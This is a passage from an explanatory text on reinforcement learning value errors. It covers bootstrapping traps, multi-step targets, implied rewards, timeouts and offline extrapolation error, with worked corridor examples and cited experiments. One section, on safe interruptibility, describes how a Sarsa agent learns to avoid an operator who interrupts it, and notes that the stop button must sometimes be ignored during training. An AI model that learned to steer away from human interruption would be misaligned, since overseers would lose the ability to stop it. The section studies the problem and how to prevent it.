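Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe how this can produce a "self-reinforcing trap":

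1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a positive reward r and reaches a similar state s′. The update raises Q(s, a).
2. Through the shared encoder, the update raises Q(s′, a) as well.
3. After enough updates, a has the highest estimate in s′, so the maximum in the target selects it.
4. The target, r + γQ(s′, a), is now higher than before. When the agent trains on the same stored step again, Q(s, a) rises further.

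If the two estimates rise together, each round replaces Q with r + γQ. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate goes from 1 to 1.99 to 2.97 and approaches r/(1 − γ) = 100. That would be correct if the action earned 1 at every step forever, but the true value is 1 if the reward comes only once and nothing follows it.

The limit of r/(1 − γ) assumes that the agent replays one step repeatedly and that the network barely distinguishes the two states. In the linear case, starting from 0, the limit is r/(1 − γk), which falls from 100 to 9.2 when k falls from 1 to 0.9. In ordinary training the agent also replays steps that start in s′, and if a earned nothing there, those updates pull Q(s′, a) back down. But if k is greater than 1/γ, as it can be when the numbers in φ(s′) are larger than those in φ(s), replaying the one step makes the estimate grow without limit. Researchers call the combination of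 bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation the *deadly triad*. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) cites it as the common explanation for unstable off-policy training.

Unlike maximization bias, the trap can occur without random errors, but it requires a positive reward, because otherwise nothing keeps pushing the estimate up.

Chen and colleagues looked for the trap in the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions. In each training batch of 32 stored steps, they counted how often the action with the highest estimated value in the next state was the action the agent had just taken. If the two were unrelated and all actions were equally common, about 1.8 steps per batch would match. The count stayed well above that throughout training.

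This is weak evidence for the trap. Alien takes place in a maze, where continuing in the same direction is often correct, so many matches would occur even with perfect values. The count also covers all sampled steps, including those without a reward, and it does not measure whether the values are too high.

Chen and colleagues ran a better test by intervening to bar the target from selecting the same action again after a rewarded step. Scores improved clearly on Alien, but on Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout the difference was small, and the unrestricted agent sometimes did slightly better. They attribute this to Alien's frequent rewards, and argue that in games with rarer rewards some self-reinforcement helps to strengthen a weak signal. The restriction also makes the target too low whenever repeating the action really is best. The trap is therefore a plausible mechanism, but the results from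 these four games do not show that it is a common cause of failure.

### Targets that change more slowly

The older copy of the network that DQN uses for its targets is a *target network*. Instead of replacing the copy at intervals, other agents move it a small fraction τ of the way towards the current network after each update:

θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄

θ stands for the current network's parameters and θ̄ for the copy's. Between replacements of the copy, raising Q(s, a) does not change the target, which interrupts the trap at its fourth step. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps its targets fixed in the same way.

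The interruption lasts only until the next replacement, when the higher estimate for Q(s′, a) enters the target and the cycle repeats. Suppose the network fits its targets fully between replacements, r is 1 and γ is 0.99. The estimate then reaches 1 after the first interval, 1.99 after the second, and 50, half its limit, after 69. With DQN's interval of 10,000 steps, that takes 690,000 steps. The target network slows the error's growth, which gives the agent time to gather contrary experience, but it doesn't change the limit. It delays correct information just as much, because information about a distant reward also has to pass back through the targets.

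### Targets that look further ahead

A *multi-step return* uses n observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

An n-step update multiplies the error in its final estimate by γⁿ instead of γ, and fewer updates separate a state from the end of the task. If each update adds a constant error b, the total approaches b/(1 − γⁿ). With γ at 0.99 and n at 10, that is about 10b instead of 100b. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) derives the same factor for critics that value a whole sequence of actions at once. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the idea to rollouts in a learned model of the environment, where longer rollouts reduce the weight of the final estimate, which tends to be optimistic.

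Multi-step targets introduce a different bias. Suppose an agent in the corridor moved right from square 2, then explored by moving left, then moved right again to square 3. The three-step target for its first move is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, although moving right is worth 9 and every estimate is correct. The target is too low because it includes the later move left, a mistake that a better policy would not repeat. Abraham and colleagues point out that, in stored experience generally, a good action gets a pessimistic target if poor actions followed it.

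Increasing n therefore reduces the error from bootstrapping but increases the error from mistakes made by other people or older policies. Many algorithms compromise by using a small fixed n or a weighted mixture of lengths, as with Sutton's λ. Generalized advantage estimation, common in language-model training, is one such mixture. Valuing a whole action sequence as one decision avoids the pessimism, but *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) notes that training a policy to choose good sequences gets harder as the sequences get longer.

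### Experiments with thousands of steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated the accumulation of errors with a task called "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted. They trained one DQN agent with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets. The training data covered every state and action evenly, so neither agent had to estimate the value of actions missing from the data.

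The two agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent had much larger value errors. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, as the formula predicts, and its success rate fell faster as the chain grew longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

The value errors are largest in the first state, where even a small error can make the agent prefer the wrong action. A wrong action there wastes only one step, so the values of the two actions differ by just 1, out of a total of about 4,000. The difference is much larger near the goal, where a wrong action wastes thousands of steps.

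Park and colleagues then trained agents to control simulated robots, using up to a billion stored steps. The table compares the same algorithm's success rates with one-step targets and with longer targets, which span 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks.

| Task | Stored steps | One-step targets | Multi-step targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 4 × 5 buttons | 1 billion | 16% | 71% |
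| Puzzle with 4 × 6 buttons | 1 billion | 16% | 36% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 100 million | 36% | 91% |
| Moving eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 0% |

The gains in the first three tasks suggest that accumulated errors had limited the one-step agent, and that more data had not removed them. These gains are weaker evidence than the lock result, because the true values in these tasks are unknown and Park and colleagues tuned each version separately. The cube task shows that there were obstacles besides value errors. An agent that learned by imitation alone, with no value function, succeeded 27% of the time there when it first chose an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it.

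Xu and colleagues returned to the combination lock and added mistakes to the data. With clean data, the one-step agent's value error grew about a thousandfold as the chain went from 512 to 4,096 states. If the Bellman errors all had the same sign and stayed the same size, a chain eight times as long would accumulate only eight times the error, so the individual errors must have grown too. One likely reason is that every run had a million updates, even though information had to travel farther in the longer chains.

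The 64-step agent stayed accurate on clean data, but its errors rose sharply once the data contained a few wrong actions. In the mildest case, each action after the first in a 64-step sequence had a 0.2% chance of being wrong, which left 88% of the sequences free of mistakes. Multi-step targets had worked well for Park and colleagues in the lock partly because their data included unbroken sequences of correct actions.

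Results on the giant humanoid maze show the same tension. Targets of 50 steps had helped considerably there, but when Abraham and colleagues trained agents on a version with sparse rewards, performance got worse as the number of steps increased. Their remedy keeps one-step targets and uses longer sequences only as limits. Training raises the estimate for an action if a stored sequence starting with that action achieved more than the estimate, since acting optimally can't be worse on average, but it doesn't lower the estimate if the sequence did badly. In environments with chance events, though, a lucky sequence can push an estimate too high.

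Xu and colleagues instead let the length vary. Their algorithm extends a target through a stored action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the behaviour in the data. On the lock, its errors were lower than those of both fixed-length agents at every chain length. On six groups of robot tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the best fixed-length method. Yet 77% of its targets were one-step targets, and none extended beyond six steps. Most of the benefit came from choosing which targets to extend. That choice depends on the critic's ranking of actions, so if the critic overrates a poor action, the algorithm can still extend a target through it.

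## When a value error amounts to a different reward

In the corridor, an agent that valued the left exit at 12 instead of 4 acted just as if the reward there were 12. The comparison was easy because all the other estimates were consistent with the wrong one. Any table of values corresponds to a reward in the same way, but knowing that reward doesn't always help predict what the agent will do.

### Calculating the implied reward

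Rearranging the Q-learning target gives a formula for the implied reward:

R_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

This is the part of an action's estimated value that the estimates for the next state do not account for. If the action ends the episode, the second term is 0. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses the formula as a step in a longer proof and shows that Q is always optimal for R_Q:

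1. The optimal values for any reward R satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)] in every state and for every action.
2. With R_Q in place of R, the two expected maximums on the right cancel and leave Q(s, a), so Q satisfies the equation.
3. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q must be the optimal values for R_Q.

The implied reward can be odd. Suppose the agent values the left exit at 12 but all its other estimates are correct. Stepping left from square 2 then has an estimate of 7.29 but leads to a square valued at 12, so its implied reward is 7.29 − 0.9 × 12 = −3.51. These values are optimal for a corridor that gives a reward of 12 at the left exit and a penalty of 3.51 for stepping left from square 2. The penalty shrinks each time the agent makes that move, because the update raises the estimate of 7.29 towards 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

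The implied reward differs from the specified reward by Q(s, a) − E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)], which is the Bellman error with a maximum in the target. A small difference in reward can therefore correspond to a large error in value.

Many critics estimate the return of the current policy rather than the best one. For them, the value of the policy's own next action replaces the maximum. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, give the formula for agents such as SAC, which receive a bonus for varying their actions:

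R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − ln π(a|s)]

The term −ln π(a|s) is the bonus, and the second average is over the policy's actions. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, and vice versa. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) extended the proof to agents without the bonus.

The reward that a set of values implies depends on which policy the values describe. If the correct values in the corridor are treated as optimal values, they imply a reward of 0 for moving right from square 1. If they are treated as the values of an agent that chooses its direction by coin toss at every step, without the bonus, the implied reward would be 8.1 − 0.9 × 8.145 = 0.77.

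### A bias in every update

Suppose the target for action a in state s is too high by b(s, a) on average, and this bias stays the same throughout training. Q-learning moves each estimate towards its average target, so the estimates settle where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + b(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

This is the equation for the optimal values under the reward r + b. The agent ends up behaving optimally for r + b, although the designer specified r. When the values are stored in a table, the usual convergence proof still applies, because the biased targets have the same average as correct targets in an environment whose reward is r + b. The bias can also be negative and deliberate, as in conservative Q-learning, an offline learning method that penalizes unfamiliar actions.

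Once the estimates have settled, they match their biased targets, so the agent's training TD errors average zero and do not reveal the bias. Detecting it requires comparing the estimates with correct targets.

Maximization bias makes the highest estimate in a state s′ too high on average. If the average excess is m(s′), every action that leads to s′ gets a bias of γm(s′), so the agent acts as if it received a bonus for entering states with noisy estimates or many actions of similar value.

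### Errors that leave choices unchanged

An error that is the same for every action in a state does not change how the actions rank. Suppose both estimates in square 2 are 3 too high. The formula then gives an implied reward that is 2.7 lower for entering square 2 and 3 higher for leaving it. The increase comes one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on entry, and the two changes cancel.

Designers use the same pattern on purpose. In *potential-based shaping*, they speed up learning by adding an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

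F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, such as a guess at how close it is to the goal. In the corridor example, Φ is −3 in square 2 and 0 elsewhere. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes in an endless task, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this term can change the best policy if episodes end in states with different potentials. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to 0.

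*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, and that no other kind of added reward does so without further assumptions about the task. Other bonuses can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper give the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle, which rode in circles to collect a bonus for progress towards its goal.

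Maximization bias can cause the same problem. It adds γm(s′) when the agent enters a state but subtracts nothing when the agent leaves, so the agent appears to earn the bonus again each time it returns.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's TD error. The second agent's higher estimates add the same amount, because they raise its target by γΦ(s′) and the estimate subtracted from that target by Φ(s). The second agent's estimates therefore stay higher by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so the two agents behave identically if they choose actions by the differences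 between estimates, as nearly all agents do.

Errors of this kind in the starting values thus affect how the agent explores, but not which policy is optimal. The effect on learning can still be large. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents on a 25 by 25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential. Agents with initial estimates of 0 quickly found the way to the goal, but those with initial estimates of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

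An error that differs between actions can also be harmless if it is small enough. A bias of at most d changes the optimal values by at most d/(1 − γ), so the best action stays best if its lead over the next best is more than twice that. But if two actions are tied, Xu shows that an arbitrarily small change in reward can determine which one the agent chooses. The agent then consistently prefers one action even though the specified reward favours neither, and it loses no reward by doing so. Xu argues that such ties help explain abrupt changes in the behaviour of language models, which can often earn the same reward with many different answers.

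### Leaving or wandering forever

In an endless task, adding a constant b to every target raises all estimates by b/(1 − γ) and changes no decision. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the same kind of shift for agents that choose higher-valued actions with higher probability. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats a constant added to the reward as a change in the initial estimates.

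Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant b to every reward can change which policy is best when episodes can end. The constant is a shaping reward with a potential of b/(γ − 1) in every state, but final states need a potential of 0. For the constant to be harmless, the last step would have to receive b/(1 − γ) instead of b, to make up for the later bonuses the agent gives up by ending the episode.

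An example shows how much this matters. Suppose every state has an exit that pays 1 and ends the episode, and five moves that earn nothing and lead to another state of the same kind. The best policy is to leave immediately. The errors in the estimates for the five moves are uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, so the highest of them is on average c = 0.05 × 4/6 = 0.033 too high, by the lemma of Thrun and Schwartz. The exit's target is simply 1, with no next state and no bias. If the agent never leaves, its estimate W for moving satisfies W = γ(W + c), which gives

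W = γc/(1 − γ)

This exceeds 1, the value of leaving, when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c) = 0.968.

| Discount factor | Estimated value of wandering forever | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | leaves |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | leaves |
| 0.98 | 1.63 | wanders |
| 0.99 | 3.30 | wanders |
| 0.999 | 33.3 | wanders |

The true value of wandering forever is 0 in every row, but the agent acts as if each move paid about 0.03. When γ is high enough, these imaginary rewards add up to more than a real reward thirty times the size of each one. Adding 0.033 to the exit as well would not help, because with γ at 0.99 the exit would need an extra 3.3 to restore the original comparison.

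Thrun and Schwartz derived the same threshold in their first theorem. They considered a path to a goal that gives a reward of 1, with an overestimate of c at every step. Q-learning succeeds only if values rise towards the goal. The last step is worth 1, and the agent values the step before it at γ(1 + c). If γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), the agent values the earlier step more than the last one, and they expect learning to fail.

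Long paths can fail even if all the values are correct except the first one, which is too high. With the same error size and five actions, a ten-step path needs a discount factor γ between 0.80 and 0.95. For paths much longer than a dozen steps, no γ works. A low γ makes distant rewards count for almost nothing, and a high γ makes values one step apart almost equal. In both cases the overestimate is larger than the difference between neighbouring values.

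Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. They tried six ways of approximating the values and varied γ from 0.1 to 0.98. At 0.98, learning failed completely even with the most successful one. With one of the less successful networks, estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

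The failure at 0.98 fits the theorem but isn't conclusive. A high discount factor can make learning harder for other reasons, and Thrun and Schwartz did not remove the bias to see whether the robot then learned. They did suggest removing it by giving every action a "pseudo-cost" equal to its expected overestimate. This amounts to training on r − b so that the agent ends up optimizing r, but it requires an estimate of b.

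More direct evidence that a small bonus per step can stop agents from finishing a task comes from imitation learning, where the bonus is in the reward itself. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for actions that resemble the expert's. One common version of this reward is always positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states, in which the expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first step before finishing gets a return of 1.06 at a γ of 0.99, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly.

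*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with always-positive rewards failed the task and continued until the time limit in every environment tested. In a task with several ways to end an episode, always-negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues address this bias by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that stopping is no longer worth 0 by default.

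Rewards learned from human preferences have a similar weakness. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a method in which the preferences do not determine a constant in the learned reward. If episodes vary in length, that constant can make ending an episode desirable or undesirable.

A stable value bias of the same size would have the same effect as these reward errors, since the agent optimizes r + b in either case. The imitation experiments do not show how often value biases are that stable.

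### Mistaking a time limit for an ending

The wandering agent overvalues continuing, but a common programming mistake makes agents undervalue it. Engineers often stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps, just to restart from a different state. If the program treats this timeout as a real ending, the target for the last step is r instead of r + γV(s′), which leaves out all the reward that would have followed.

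Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect in a gridworld with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, γ is 0.99, and training episodes stop after three steps. In squares that are not next to a goal, a third of the updates come from an episode's last step and have no next value in their target. The estimate therefore settles at

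V(s) = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × V(s′)

where s′ is the best neighbouring square. A square five moves from the 50 gets an estimate of 6.9 for going there, when the true value is 43.1. A square next to the 20 gets the correct estimate of 19 for going there. The agent always heads for the nearer goal. When Pardo and colleagues kept V(s′) in the target at timeouts, the agent learned to go for the larger reward, even though training episodes were still only three steps long.

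The bias here is −0.33V(s′), so it depends on the estimates themselves. It is simpler to describe this agent as having the right reward and a discount factor of 0.66 instead of 0.99.

The mistake also matters for neural networks. Pardo and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps. With timeouts handled correctly, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a smaller benefit for walking robots. They could learn without the correction, but adding it raised their total reward by about 10% to 20%.

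*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that a value of 0 after an episode ends underestimates a future of positive rewards but overestimates a future of penalties. If the time limit is part of the task, as in a match of fixed length, leaving out later rewards is correct, but the agent then needs to know how much time remains.

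This bias also changes during training. A robot that falls over quickly never reaches the time limit, but as it improves, more of its episodes end in a timeout. Experience stored earlier in training therefore has a smaller share of timeouts than the agent's current experience.

### When the implied reward predicts behaviour

An implied reward always exists, so finding one is not evidence that the agent has a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every policy is optimal for a reward that is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Preferring simple explanations does not exclude this reward, because describing it takes hardly more information than describing the policy. The behaviour also fits an agent that tries to minimize the negative of this reward.

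A table of values contains more information than behaviour alone. If the environment and discount factor are known and the values are assumed to be optimal, the table determines a single reward, but so would a table of random numbers.

*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves that any language model, however well or badly trained, can be read as a set of optimal values for some reward, if optimality includes a bonus for varied actions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a stronger result, in which a model trained to predict text contains a useful general reward. This result assumes that the text came from near-optimal experts, and that assumption makes the reward meaningful.

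Implied rewards can be informative in practice. Garg and colleagues learned values from expert demonstrations without seeing the true rewards, and the rewards implied by those values correlated strongly with the true ones. Their method also limits the possible rewards, for instance by penalizing large ones. Hejna and Sadigh add a similar penalty, partly because a valid implied reward can otherwise change sharply between almost identical states.

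An implied reward helps explain the behavior of an agent with biased values if that reward stays roughly the same as training continues and predicts what the agent does when the task changes. The implied penalty of 3.51 in the corridor fails this test because further training removes it. The wandering agent's implied reward of 0.033 per move does better. With γ at 0.99, it predicts that the agent will still wander if the exit reward is 3 but will leave if it is 4.

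The implied reward predicts how the agent responds to a new exit reward, but not to a new set of actions. Suppose each state has two moves instead of five, the exit gives a reward of 2, and the agent trains again. If each move really gave a reward of 0.033, wandering would still be worth 3.3, and the agent would stay. But with only two moves, the overestimate falls to 0.05/3 = 0.017 and the estimated value of wandering falls to 1.65, so the agent leaves. To predict the agent's response to both kinds of change, we need to know how the bias arises.

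The bias may also change while the task stays the same. If training reduces the largest error from 0.05 to 0.01, the estimated value of wandering falls from 3.3 to 0.66, and the agent starts leaving through the original exit. While the errors shrink slowly, r + b with the current b describes the agent well. If b fluctuates quickly around a fixed average, small updates smooth out the fluctuations, and the agent optimizes r plus the average bias. If b drifts about as fast as the estimates can follow, they never settle on the optimal values for any r + b. The table still implies a reward at any given moment, but that reward may no longer describe the agent a few thousand updates later.

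## Which errors new experience corrects and which it leaves in place

A biased value estimate acts like a changed reward only while the bias lasts, and how long it lasts depends partly on whether the estimate is too high or too low. Agents gather evidence against overestimates by trying the actions they overvalue, but underestimates can last indefinitely because agents avoid the actions they undervalue.

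### Why low estimates outlast high ones

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which ends the episode. Action A always gives a reward of 10 and action B always gives 9, and the step size α is 0.5. If the agent values A correctly but estimates B at 12, it takes B twice, and the estimate falls to 10.5 and then to 9.75. From then on the agent takes A, so its estimate for B stays 0.75 too high, but this does no harm because A is the better action.

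Now suppose the agent values B correctly but estimates A at 7, an error of the same size. Two tries of A would again be enough, raising its estimate to 8.5 and then to 9.25, above B's 9. But the agent takes B, receives the 9 it expected, and learns nothing about A, so without exploration the error is permanent. If the agent acts at random one time in ten, it takes A in one episode out of 20, so the two tries take 40 episodes on average.

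Random rewards can produce the low estimate. Suppose B still gives 9, but A gives 8 or 12 with equal probability. The agent tries A once, keeps an average of A's rewards, and goes on taking A while that average is at least 9. Half of all agents get 8 on the first try and never take A again. About 4% more give up on A later, when enough 8s pull the average below 9, so 54% end up avoiding the better action. The others' estimates approach the true value of 10. Overestimates, by contrast, get corrected. If A gave 6 or 10, for an average of 8, a lucky agent would keep taking it only until its average fell below 9, which is certain to happen eventually.

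Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which jumps on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They argued that people and organizations can seem averse to risk or novelty simply because they learn by repeating what has worked. Slower learning weakens the effect. If an agent starts with an estimate of 10 for A and moves it only a tenth of the way towards each payment, it still values A at 9.8 after receiving 8, so it tries A again. But Denrell and March point out that slow learners also stay longer with actions that really are bad.

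A learner can underestimate an action without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Its estimate is the average of all the payoffs it has sampled. Final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative one. Ten new payoffs bring a first average of +1 down to about 0.17 on average, while a single new payoff brings a first average of −1 up only to −0.67. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation and disappears as the learner keeps sampling. Denrell proves that the bias also affects learners who move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each payoff, as TD learning does with a constant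 step size.

People do not always show the effect. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert report two experiments in which payoffs depended on a state that changed over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk.

In tasks with several steps, a low estimate can keep an agent away from a whole region. Suppose the agent in the corridor values the right exit at 3 instead of 10, and its other estimates are consistent with that. In square 2, it estimates that moving right is worth about 2.9 and moving left 3.6, so it goes left. In square 3, it also prefers to turn back, because 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 is more than 3. If it explores one time in ten, it makes the two unlikely moves in a row needed to reach the right exit directly on about one in 400 visits to square 2.

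This asymmetry is a reason to give untried actions high initial values, since new experience usually corrects values that are too high. Some agents with several critics explore optimistically for the same reason.

### When trying an action does not correct its value

Trying an action corrects an overestimate of its value only if the experience gives the agent a better target. With noisy rewards, the correction can be very slow, as it was in Van Hasselt's roulette experiment.

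In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) use *corrective feedback* to mean that an agent tries an overvalued action and learns its true value. They argue that bootstrapping can interrupt this process. If the estimate for square 3 in the corridor is too high, repeatedly stepping there from square 2 only passes the error on to square 2's estimate, because the correction has to start at the exit.

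An agent corrects its errors slowly if it seldom visits the states where they originate. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a tree with seven states on three levels, where the agent moves down to the left or right and receives a reward only at the bottom. Every episode visits the top state, but an agent that chooses at random reaches each of the four bottom states in only one episode out of four. The top state therefore gets the most updates, many of them towards wrong targets. This only delays learning if a table stores each state's value separately, but in a network that shares parameters between states, an update at the top can also make a correct estimate at the bottom wrong.

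In some tasks with 2^H states, the number of rounds of updates provably grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H), even if the agent's features can represent the optimal values almost exactly. This bound grows exponentially with H, but slowly when γ is close to 1. Increasing H by 10 multiplies the bound by 2.9 if γ is 0.9, but by only 1.1 if γ is 0.99.

Kumar and colleagues also trained networks on small environments whose true values they could calculate. They supplied every possible transition, so a lack of exploration could not explain the results. When they weighted the transitions by how often the current policy would visit them, the value error fell quickly, then settled well above zero. When they instead used a mixture of past policies, as in training on stored experience, the error sometimes jumped, and returns fell when it did. With sparse rewards, the agent failed to learn. These results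 show that value errors can survive repeated visits, but because the measurements count both overestimates and underestimates, they do not show that the surviving errors are optimistic.

The DisCor algorithm gives more weight to transitions whose targets are probably accurate. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than SAC's. This supports the diagnosis, although reweighting transitions can also help learning in other ways.

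### How interruptions enter an agent's values

A person who intervenes during training changes the agent's experience too. Suppose an operator watches square 3 of the corridor and overrides the agent there with probability p, making it walk left. The agent otherwise always heads right. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, including forced ones, so its value for moving right from square 2 settles at

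Q(2, right) = 0.9 × [(1 − p) × 10 + p × 0.9 × Q(2, right)]

Sarsa's value for moving right is 9 without interruptions, 7.56 with p at 0.5, and 3.32 with p at 0.9. Going to the left exit is worth 3.6, so at p = 0.9 Sarsa learns to go left and avoid the operator. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in square 3 whatever the operator makes the agent do, so its value for moving right stays at 9, provided the agent sometimes gets through to the exit.

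*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside, which the designer considers more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not.

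The difference comes from the target, so a small change to the target fixes Sarsa. Safe-Sarsa's target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. Ordinary Sarsa's value of 3.32 is correct for the policy the agent follows, which includes the interruptions. It is wrong only as an estimate of what the agent could earn without them, which the designer wanted it to learn.

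The proof for Q-learning makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the step sizes meet the usual conditions for convergence.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its own choices approach the best ones.

Because the agent must keep trying every action, interruptions can't always succeed. Orseau and Armstrong make the agent obey the stop button with a probability that can rise towards 1, but not too fast. For example, it can be 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so on the 10,000th visit the agent still has a 1% chance of ignoring the button. The guarantee requires some disobedience during training, which could be unacceptable where a single failure is dangerous.

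The interruption must also work by changing the agent's action. If the operator instead ended the episode without a reward on 70% of attempts to leave by the right exit, the interruption would be part of the environment. Q-learning would then value the exit at 3 and go left, just as Sarsa does. The original warehouse problem has this form, because the robot experiences the shutdown as a consequence of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe in the same sense.

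### Values for actions that are not in the data

In offline learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates by acting. Optimistic errors therefore last as long as pessimistic ones, and they distort the learning targets more.

Suppose the dataset for the corridor comes from an agent that walked right from square 2 to the exit. It contains no moves to the left, so the estimates for those moves never change. If the initial estimate for moving left from square 3 is 15, the target for the step from 2 to 3 is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 instead of 9. More passes over the data only bring the estimate for that step closer to 13.5. An agent that could act would step left from square 3, arrive in square 2, and get a target of 0.9 × 13.5 = 12.15, which would start to lower the estimate of 15.

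If the initial estimate were 5 instead of 15, it would do no harm, because the maximum would be the estimate of 10 for moving right. An error in a missing action's estimate therefore affects the maximum only if it makes that action look best. As with maximization bias, the risk grows with the number of missing actions, and when actions are continuous, almost all of them are missing.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*. They proved that Q-learning with a table and a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for an altered environment. There, each recorded action leads to the next states with the frequencies in the data, and each action missing from the data ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value estimate. In the corridor example, the agent acts optimally for a version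 of the corridor in which stepping left from square 3 gives a reward of 15.

No amount of training on the same data changes this implied reward. In the real corridor, where the move gives no reward, the agent steps left from square 3 to square 2, steps right again, and repeats this forever. It never reaches either exit, although its data included a route to the better one.

### The experiments behind BCQ and BEAR

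The first experiments to isolate the problem in deep reinforcement learning used small simulated robots. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents offline to control Hopper, a one-legged robot, with three kinds of data:

- **Final buffer:** another DDPG agent trained for a million steps with large random variations in its actions, and the offline agent learned from everything it had stored.
- **Concurrent:** an ordinary agent and an offline agent trained side by side for a million steps. Both learned from the same stored experience, but only the ordinary agent chose actions.
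- **Imitation:** a trained expert supplied a million steps.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. There was still a large gap between them in every trial. Only the agent that collected the data could learn from its own mistakes, because the offline agent's mistakes did not appear in the data. On expert data, the offline agent soon chose actions the expert had never taken and failed to learn the task.

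Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the choice of actions:

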